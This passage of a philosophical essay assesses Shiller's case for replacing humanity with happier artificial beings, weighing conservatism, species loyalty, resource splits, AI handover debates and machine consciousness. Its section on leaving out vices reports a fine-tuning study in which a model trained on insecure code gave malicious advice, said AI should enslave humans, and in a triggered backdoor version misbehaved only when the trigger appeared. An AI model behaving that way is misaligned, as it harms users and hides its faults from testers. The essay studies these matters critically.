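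Shiller's proposal would not destroy any existing person, since everyone now alive would live out their life. Cohen's bias therefore counts against it only if humanity is a valuable thing in its own right, in addition to the people who belong to it at any moment. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think of humanity this way. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to a forest. Every tree eventually dies, so anyone who wants to keep the forest needs new trees, but they needn't want more forests.

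It is unclear how much weight this reason carries. In a passage that Philosophy, et cetera (2008) quotes, Cohen says that we should not replace valuable things "even (within limits) by something more valuable", and he calls conservatism an expensive taste. He does not say where the limits are. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him warning readers not to expect an answer, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute. This gap is serious because Shiller's gains are enormous if they are real. In the earlier example of ten people and their successors, replacement roughly tripled total well-being, and the reason to keep humanity would also have to outweigh a similar gain in every later generation.

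Some philosophers doubt that Cohen has found a separate reason. The critic at Philosophy, et cetera agrees that we wouldn't trade our loved ones for better relationships with strangers, but thinks this only shows that love distorts our preferences, though often fortunately so. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to the things in our lives and that severing those attachments hurts. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value.

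These explanations would make the case for keeping humanity less secure. A reason that depends on our attachment to humanity will fade if people come to love their artificial children and care less about the species. Shiller permits replacement only through persuasion, which would presumably have that effect if it succeeded. Toby Handfield similarly thinks that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it. A reason based on humanity's history would outlast our attachments, but we would still have to weigh it against a very large gain in well-being.

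Cohen's bias might also count against improving humans, which many people would prefer to replacing them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether it poses a new challenge to human enhancement. If human nature as it stands is what is valuable, then editing out our vices would also replace something valuable with something better.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we have reason to keep humanity going because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. He needs this reason because, on his account of conditional reasons, the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them. In passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, he bases humanity's final value on our "unique capacities" for complex language and rational thought, along with our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and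 our sense of history.

Under Shiller's assumptions, artificial beings could have all these capacities, so ours would no longer be unique. If the capacities are all that matters, beings who have more of them should be at least as worth having. Frick could reply that the capacities explain why humanity is valuable, but that we should cherish the particular thing that has them. That reply would rely on Cohen's idea that a better replacement doesn't cancel our reason to keep the original.

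Frick also says that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it, and that humanity should survive "in a flourishing state" rather than merely endure. Finneron-Burns objects that humans die, so we can't preserve humanity without making more of them. She is right, but this requires only enough new people to replace those who die. A few flourishing communities might satisfy Frick, and Shiller has already offered to keep some.

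### Siding with our own kind

Shiller suspects that attachment to humanity is a bias, like favouring our own sex, subculture or race, and asks us to set it aside when we judge his argument. He reasonably calls it *ad hoc* to treat naturalness as a chief virtue, since smallpox was natural too. But people who love humanity don't usually love it because undirected natural forces produced it, so rejecting naturalness does little to discredit their attachment.

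Bernard Williams defended this attachment in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reconstructs and supports. Williams thinks humans matter more to us, but not from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks it has none. If a critic says we should care about rationality or sentience instead of species, Williams asks why. If the answer is that they matter to us, so does being human. If the answer is that they are simply better, he thinks the critic is imagining that the universe itself favors some things over others. In a summary of his lecture for the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams describes this as projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

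Williams also thinks that favouring humans works differently from racism. Racists tend either to discriminate without giving reasons or to give bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason and seldom look for a deeper one. Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, because a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, but he concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice. The difference therefore doesn't refute Shiller's comparison, though the comparison needs more argument than he gives it.

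A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises a better objection. Valuing complex culture isn't just a preference for humans, because the same standard also ranks some animals above others. Well-being is an even clearer case. We may value it from a human point of view, but that doesn't make it a preference for humans, since we can ask how well life goes for a human, a deer or a machine.

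Williams imagines aliens, smarter and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspects that philosophers who reject loyalty to the species would have no good way to resist. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts his view that the only question left at that point is which side you are on.

That question suits a war, but Shiller isn't proposing one. Williams's comparison with an ethnic or cultural group that resists domination or assimilation is more helpful, because assimilation can happen without violence. A small language may die out because parents choose to raise their children in a larger one. Nobody has wronged anybody, and the children may well be better off. The last speakers still have reason to regret the loss and to try to keep the language alive, though that reason would hardly justify every means of doing so.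 Loyalty to our species could give us a similar reason, and Grau explicitly declines to say how strong such a reason is.

### Cases without killing

Many examples that make replacement seem monstrous involve violence or coercion, which Shiller rules out. Nina Panickssery, a critic of AI successionism (the view that AI should take humanity's place), says she would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she thinks most people do.

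Almost everyone would refuse with her, but sterilising or killing people against their will is wrong whoever takes their place. If her relatives instead freely decided to have artificial children, she might be sad, but she would have no obvious right to stop them. Her love for her family is also love for particular people, and nobody yet loves the particular humans who would be born in 2300. That leaves her wish for there to be human descendants at all, which is probably very common and isn't obviously irrational. Shiller asks people to reconsider this preference, and we do sometimes decide not to act on preferences that biology gave us.

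Scott Alexander's example has the same problem, as he recognises. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, yet he expects nearly everyone to side with humanity. By comparison, he thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. But he attributes his verdict to rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept AI successors who didn't want to replace us by force.

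We can take the killing out of his example. Suppose the aliens stop at a distance and politely ask us to have no more children, because they would be much happier here than our descendants. Most people would think we could refuse, and Shiller agrees that we may do nothing wrong by staying. But he also thinks it would be good and decent to step aside, and few people would tell us that if aliens were asking. The aliens even have a better claim than Shiller's artificial beings, since they already exist and would be disappointed. This version is a real problem for Shiller, although someone who accepts his premises could answer that we are being selfish again.

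In another example, someone offers a visitor enjoying a forest the chance to replace it with artificial plants that are superior in every respect the visitor can name. The offer sounds absurd, partly because we picture plastic. One reader responds by imagining a forest that really would be better, with trees the size of redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms at night, bears that never attack and no mosquitoes. Many people would be delighted to have such a forest somewhere. The reader would gladly give up some worse forests for it, but would not replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable.

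This reply seems right, and it shows that the plastic version mostly tests whether we trust the person selling the plants. We suspect that the list of respects left something out. That is a good reason to be careful about a designer's theory of well-being, but not a reason to refuse an improvement we know to be real. Once we imagine a better forest, our remaining reluctance is about losing the last of the old forests.

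### What counts as humanity

It is harder to say what we would lose if "humanity" doesn't simply mean our species. Finneron-Burns considers several cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but humanity arguably does not. In one, only a man and a woman are left, and they can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make art or scientific discoveries. People who fear extinction would find little comfort in either case, which suggests that they care about what humans can do and how well humans live.

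If humanity is a set of capacities, it could continue without humans. Finneron-Burns points out that Toby Ord counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity, and Bostrom counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth. On these definitions, Shiller's artificial beings would be humanity's next generation. She notes that this way of thinking invites a conclusion like Shiller's, that artificial beings who live better lives should replace us.

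She rejects that conclusion by requiring human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on Williams, she argues that it matters to us whether humans or robots write the symphonies, even if it doesn't matter to the universe. She also says that if intelligent life continued without humans, this would be no better than human extinction. That is hard to accept, because even someone who deeply regretted the end of our species could be glad that somebody was left to read our books.

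In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli finds her defence unpersuasive because she doesn't show that kinship with human bodies is a strong enough reason to guide our choices. He begins instead with what each of us fundamentally is. According to animalism, we are biological organisms, so a non-biological AI could never be one of us. According to psychological views, we are minds, and a brain transplant could in principle move one of us into another body. If the right mental states can also exist in a machine, some AI systems might count as one of us. Sauchelli doubts that current systems do, because he isn't convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

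Even if artificial beings could count as some of us, the ones Shiller describes might not. Sauchelli imagines a later biological species that speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture, and he suspects that at least some participants in the debate about extinction would not regard this change as our extinction. Frick imagines human generations that each start with no knowledge of the ones before, and thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be gone. If cultural lineage is what matters, artificial beings who grew up with our history might continue that lineage better than humans who had forgotten it. But they would have to stay enough like us to care about our history, and Shiller's beings vary so much that they might not.

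Defining humanity to include our artificial successors can't settle whether we should replace ourselves. The right successors may satisfy people who value human capacities or culture, but those who value the species will still have lost it, even if we call its successors human.

### A very small share for humans

These disagreements would matter less if keeping humans took very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They say the split is about 99.99% as good for a total utilitarian as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and may be at least 90% as desirable from an ordinary human perspective as giving humans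 everything.

The utilitarian figure is correct if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The sacrifice could still be large in absolute terms. If all the resources could support ten trillion digital minds, the share given to humans could have supported a billion of them, so a strict utilitarian would still prefer to give humans nothing.

The 90% estimate for humans is less secure. One ten-thousandth of future wealth would equal all of today's wealth only if the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. Shulman and Bostrom expect wealth to grow by many orders of magnitude, but growth alone isn't enough to support the estimate. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth improves human life by the same amount. Getting 0.01% instead of everything would then lose us four of these improvements. That is a loss of only 10% if having everything would give us forty of them, which would take 10<sup>40</sup>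 times the wealth at which life is worth nothing. The estimate therefore requires that extra wealth eventually does almost nothing for us. That is plausible for comfort and security, since a person can use only so much housing, but less so for someone who wants a human civilisation spread across the galaxy.

Shiller is concerned with one planet, where resources are much more limited. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and 0.01% of that is a little larger than Northern Ireland. At a hundred people per square kilometre, it would hold about one and a half million people, which is a token population of the kind Shiller would allow and far fewer than eight billion. With 1% of the land, there could be about 150 million humans, and the utilitarian would give up 1% of the possible total.

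Humans would also have to keep their share. On Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative figures, the energy that sustains one human could sustain 120 digital minds, so dividing energy this way would leave about 1.2 million digital minds for every human. If the digital minds had equal votes, they could end the arrangement whenever they liked. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, and they compare the humans to other minorities protected at some expense, including white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they worry that it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent, and that a special privilege for humans could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

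If a small human population can last alongside the artificial beings, that seriously weakens the case for complete replacement. Shiller's argument from scarcity is strong when humans use most of the planet, but replacing the last ten-thousandth of our share would add only about a ten-thousandth to total welfare. Cohen's bias toward existing value, Frick's view that humanity has final value, or Williams's loyalty to our species would need very little weight to justify keeping that much. But none of them obviously justifies keeping eight billion humans on a crowded planet if each could make room for many happier beings. Shiller could stop arguing for extinction and still argue for replacing nearly all of us.

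## Other proposals for AI to succeed humanity, and whether the successors would be conscious

Others proposed before Shiller that machines should take humanity's place, and many more have done so since 2017. They disagree about what would make a successor better than us, whether humans would have to disappear, and who should decide. Shiller says that artificial beings would have greater well-being, that humans should die out or very nearly so, and that nobody may force the change on the unwilling.

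### Better in what way?

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea of AI succeeding humanity in his book *Mind Children* (1988). A record of predictions at Elon University quotes him in 1995 on building "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions", by which he meant robots. Being suited to the conditions is a weak reason for anything to inherit the Earth, since many bacteria are suited to them too. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, begins with people's wish for longer lives and better minds, and predicts that we will eventually use nanotechnology to replace our brains entirely. The successors he describes are altered versions of us, so humans would not have to give way to separate beings.

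The philosopher Eric Dietrich's proposal is much closer to Shiller's. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argues that humans are destroying other species and that much of our cruelty to one another comes from evolution, so education won't cure it. His main examples are rape and child abuse, though many researchers dispute the evolutionary explanations he relies on. He proposes that we build machines that keep our art and science but lack our vices, and then "exit, stage left".

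Like Dietrich, Shiller blames evolution for our failings, but Dietrich thinks machines would be better than us because they would behave better, whether or not they were happier. Dietrich therefore wants successors who leave other species in peace, while Shiller suggests in a footnote that animals be replaced too.

Dietrich also considers an objection that Shiller doesn't. Machines that inherit a complete scientific outlook may find nothing mysterious, and without awe they may produce no art or profound science. He replies that they would still have the problems of philosophy, above all the problem of why they are conscious. But this reply depends on their being conscious, since a machine that felt nothing might write excellent papers about consciousness without ever wondering about it.

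Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the history of the universe into four stages, marked by stars, planets, life and now designed entities. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand an intelligence and therefore change it faster. Sutton thinks we should be proud of bringing about this fourth stage. But his account doesn't require the designed entities to feel anything, so the universe could reach the fourth stage even if it contained no conscious beings.

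Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, does care whether the successors would be conscious. In September 2025, he organised an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. The astronomer Martin Rees explicitly states a similar condition in an episode of Faggella's podcast titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

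Faggella's view is therefore closer to Shiller's than Sutton's is, but its standard is vaguer. He hopes for forms of moral value that humans could never dream of, and it is hard to see how anyone could check for those. By contrast, we have some idea what it would be for an artificial being to have a happy friendship, and could at least look for signs of one.

### Successors as insurance

One can want artificial successors without thinking they would be better than humans. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. They propose artificial successors as a fallback in case climate change or some other disaster kills us anyway. They suggest humanoid robots that learn our salient characteristics by imitation, with an algorithm choosing which ones to keep.

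*Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, takes the same position on timing. Its author thinks it is worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but objects to choosing one on the grounds that it would be better than us. This view avoids most of the objections to Shiller. It requires no sacrifice from anyone, and someone who feels loyal to humanity can accept it, because the alternative is an Earth with neither humans nor anyone who remembers them.

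The philosopher Alexandre Erler argues in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, that money spent on successors might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. The successors also look like unreliable insurance if the disaster is a hostile superintelligence, which might want their computing power for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors could be ready to resist it. Erler answers that if friendly machines could defeat the superintelligence after our extinction, they could presumably have defeated it before.

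This is a good objection about that one disaster, but it doesn't apply to pandemics or climate change. Erler also concedes that it might be irresponsible to plan only for success.

### Who gets to decide

Sutton thinks that succession will happen whatever we decide. His argument in the interview has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
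2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. The last step of his argument is the doubtful one, since the most intelligent people don't run most countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if the argument works, it is a forecast about power and gives no reason to welcome the result. Sutton says some of the possible outcomes are bad.

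He adds that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which is also Shiller's condition. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast. If succession will happen because humanity can't agree on anything, it will also happen to people who object.

Patel presses Sutton on whether we should think of AIs as our offspring. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. So kinship alone is no reason to hand anyone power. Sutton replies that most people already have little influence over the world and that humanity's record is poor. Patel answers that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change it was before supporting one.

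Few people at Faggella's symposium seem to have worried about permission. Vox describes a biologist there who wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution and ours. Only a select group of people would make it through. Shiller's thesis doesn't support such a plan.

### Ruling humans and replacing them

"AI successionism" can mean that AI takes control of the future, or that artificial beings replace humans as the ones whose experience matters. Either could happen without the other. Humans could live comfortably for a million years under an AI government. Or, until the last of them died, they could hold every position of power while their numbers dwindled and artificial children took their place.

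The main public dispute in late 2026 was about handing control to AI, rather than about the replacement of humanity that Shiller defends. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. She reports that people who build AI in San Francisco often treat this as one of the better outcomes.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had reached a consensus that people should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected this the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Amanda Castro,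 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's own writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders support the original charge.

Supporters of handing decisions over to AI often argue by analogy with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers. This argument is about competence, and an AI that felt nothing could in principle govern well, so doubts about machine consciousness barely affect it. Those doubts could defeat the case for replacement, because Shiller's argument requires that the artificial beings' lives go well. It doesn't require them to be better than us at running anything.

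Handing control to an AI could still lead to replacement. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike and fully aligned AI arrange the world as it sees fit. If that AI found Shiller's argument convincing, it might try to replace us. Shiller would allow it to use only persuasion, but nobody knows whether we would have much choice if a superintelligence tried to persuade us.

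The two ideas are also hard to tell apart in public statements. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses a post in which Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, and many readers took Musk to be endorsing our replacement. But Mills reports him saying that humans will become like pet Labradors, which implies that we would survive.

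Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label "AI successionism" draws attention to people who want entirely new machines to replace us, and away from people who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for example, has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after his death. Torres doubts that posthumans would spare the resources to keep ordinary humans alive.

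This is a fair criticism of the label, and Minsky is a good example of what it leaves out. It is less fair to Samuel, whose report separates successionists from transhumanists and describes both at the symposium. The prediction is also weaker than the criticism of the label. Torres concedes that some people favour coexistence with posthumans, and that Amodei, who has written about digital minds, would probably never say that our species should die out. Someone can favour a thing that might lead to extinction without favouring extinction itself. And posthumans would need very little goodwill to spare the tiny share of resources that a small human population requires.

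The distinction between uploading humans and replacing them matters for Shiller's thesis. If uploading preserves the person, a world of uploaded humans might have no biological humans left without having lost anyone, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction. Shiller's successors, however, are new beings, and the humans who make way for them die.

### A future of zombies

Shiller assumed in 2017, as his first premise, that we will be able to build conscious minds. Five years later, he explained how we might come to believe we had built them when we hadn't.

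In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, Shiller (2022) expects people to judge whether artificial friends are conscious in the same way they judge dogs. Few dog owners have a theory of consciousness, but they think their dogs are conscious because the dogs act in ways that feelings would explain. Companies will have reasons to make artificial friends insist that they have inner lives, and systems that learn from human writing may do so without anyone intending it. When Shiller asked GPT-3, an early language model, whether it felt like something to be GPT-3, it answered that it did.

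Experts could correct the public if they agreed, but Shiller thinks they are unlikely to agree on a theory of consciousness within thirty years. He sees little progress towards consensus since 1990. Rival research programmes start from different assumptions, academics gain by sticking to one theory, and serious views on which things are conscious range from "nothing" to "everything".

Meanwhile, people would grow attached to their digital friends and relatives, who might gain a say in decisions themselves. It would then be very hard to persuade anyone of a theory that implies these beings feel nothing. Businesses would keep building whatever the public accepted, and the easiest systems to build might be what Shiller calls "zombies", which act as we do but have no experiences. The future could look vibrant but contain no joy. He compares this outcome to the extinction of our species and warns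 that we might never find out it had happened.

One reader replied that the opposite mistake would be worse, because we might create vast numbers of suffering minds without recognising them. Shiller thinks this less likely, because he regards suffering as a specialised state that natural selection produced for creatures with our limitations, and doubts that engineers would create it by accident. But if he is right, joy may well be just as unlikely to arise by accident. Artificial beings would then have wonderful lives only if somebody understood consciousness well enough to design them that way, and Shiller says we are nowhere near that.

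In January 2026, Shiller and colleagues at Rethink Priorities published *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which tries to measure the uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious. The model estimates how strongly a system's features support consciousness under each of a range of rival views, then combines the results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

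This is a sensible way to organise disagreement, but it doesn't establish which view is right. If the true theory is one that few experts find plausible, the combined figure will be misleading. The result also concerns systems that nobody designed to be conscious, unlike the beings in Shiller's thesis. It shows most clearly how far we are from the confidence that anyone would want before giving up the species.

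### What zombies would be worth

Erler is more open than most people would be to the idea that the future might still have some value if our successors were zombies. If beliefs, desires and memories depend only on how a system processes information, a system could have them without feeling anything. If a person also survives as long as enough of these states continue, we could survive as unconscious machines. That might even be good for us, if a life can go well through knowledge, achievement or getting what one wants.

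Erler finds these assumptions disputable and the conclusion hard to believe. He asks how many of us would choose extra years of something like sleepwalking, with no awareness of what we were doing, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would consciously read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make unprecedented advances in science and culture with no conscious observer anywhere.

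A zombie's novel could be very valuable to a human who enjoyed it, but after replacement no humans would be left to enjoy it. Some philosophers may still insist that knowledge is good even when nobody is aware of having it. But letting humanity die out for the sake of such knowledge would be strange, and Shiller wouldn't ask us to, since he calls a zombie future deeply tragic.

### Leaving out the vices

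Shiller's second premise is that designers could leave out human vices and frailties. Dietrich describes how this might work. He thinks the mind is a kind of computation, so once we know which algorithms govern it, we can remove at least some of those that make us behave abominably.

Engineers don't build current AI systems this way. They train large networks on human writing and then adjust the resulting behaviour, without first identifying the algorithm behind a trait such as spite. Patel describes the results as entities we don't fully understand, which undercuts Sutton's claim that design brings understanding. The robots in Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal would learn by imitating people, who sometimes behave badly. Their algorithm would have to select the traits worth copying, and someone would first have to specify which traits are good.

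In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues gave an example of how hard it is to control an AI's character. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the model did not show this broader misbehaviour.

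The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to corrupt the model, and what the examples implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write bad code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The model then misbehaved more broadly only when the trigger was present, so anyone who tested it without the trigger would have thought it harmless.

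These experiments don't show that good character is impossible to build. If the effects of a little training in bad conduct can spread so widely, the effects of training in good conduct might too. The experiments also concern outward behaviour in particular models, and Shiller could wait for better methods. But he needs designers who can choose a being's traits, and in these experiments the researchers changed traits they never set out to change. An unintended flaw in the first artificial generation could make life worse for all the later ones, especially if the first generation designed them.

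### Mistakes that nobody can undo

We make most large decisions without being certain, and Shiller could say that replacement is no different. The difference is that we can usually change our minds. The earlier example of ten people helps to show how much this matters. In each later generation, total well-being is 500 with humans and 2,700 with artificial beings. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the artificial beings are conscious, that zombies count for nothing, and that one more generation of research would settle the question. Leaving out the small loss to people already alive, the totals over ten generations are:

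| Policy | If they are conscious | If they are zombies | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humanity now | 27,000 | 0 | 10,800 |
| Wait one generation, then replace only if they are conscious | 24,800 | 5,000 | 12,920 |
| Keep humanity | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

On these figures, waiting is best even for someone who cares only about total well-being. Replacing humanity at once would be better only if the chance that the successors would be conscious were above about 69%. Over a hundred generations, the threshold rises to about 96%, because a one-generation delay takes up a smaller share of the future and a mistake lasts much longer.

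Uncertainty about the artificial beings' character strengthens the case for waiting. In the table, the worst outcome is an empty future, worth zero. If the artificial beings were conscious and cruel to one another, the future could be worth far less than zero.

If research never settles whether the machines would be conscious, as Shiller fears, there is nothing to gain by waiting, and the expected total favours replacement whenever the chance of consciousness is above about 19%. Few people would end all human experience for the sake of machines that had about an 81% chance of feeling nothing, but anyone who decides by expected totals has to accept that gamble. One could take this as a reason to reject the method when the loss is permanent.

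Shiller's gentle method of replacement helps a little, because people could reverse the policy while enough of them were still young enough to have children. The token human communities that he allows for the sake of diversity would be a better safeguard, since they could repopulate the Earth if the artificial beings turned out to be zombies. But by then many of those humans would have artificial friends and children, and would have to accept that these friends and children had never felt anything.
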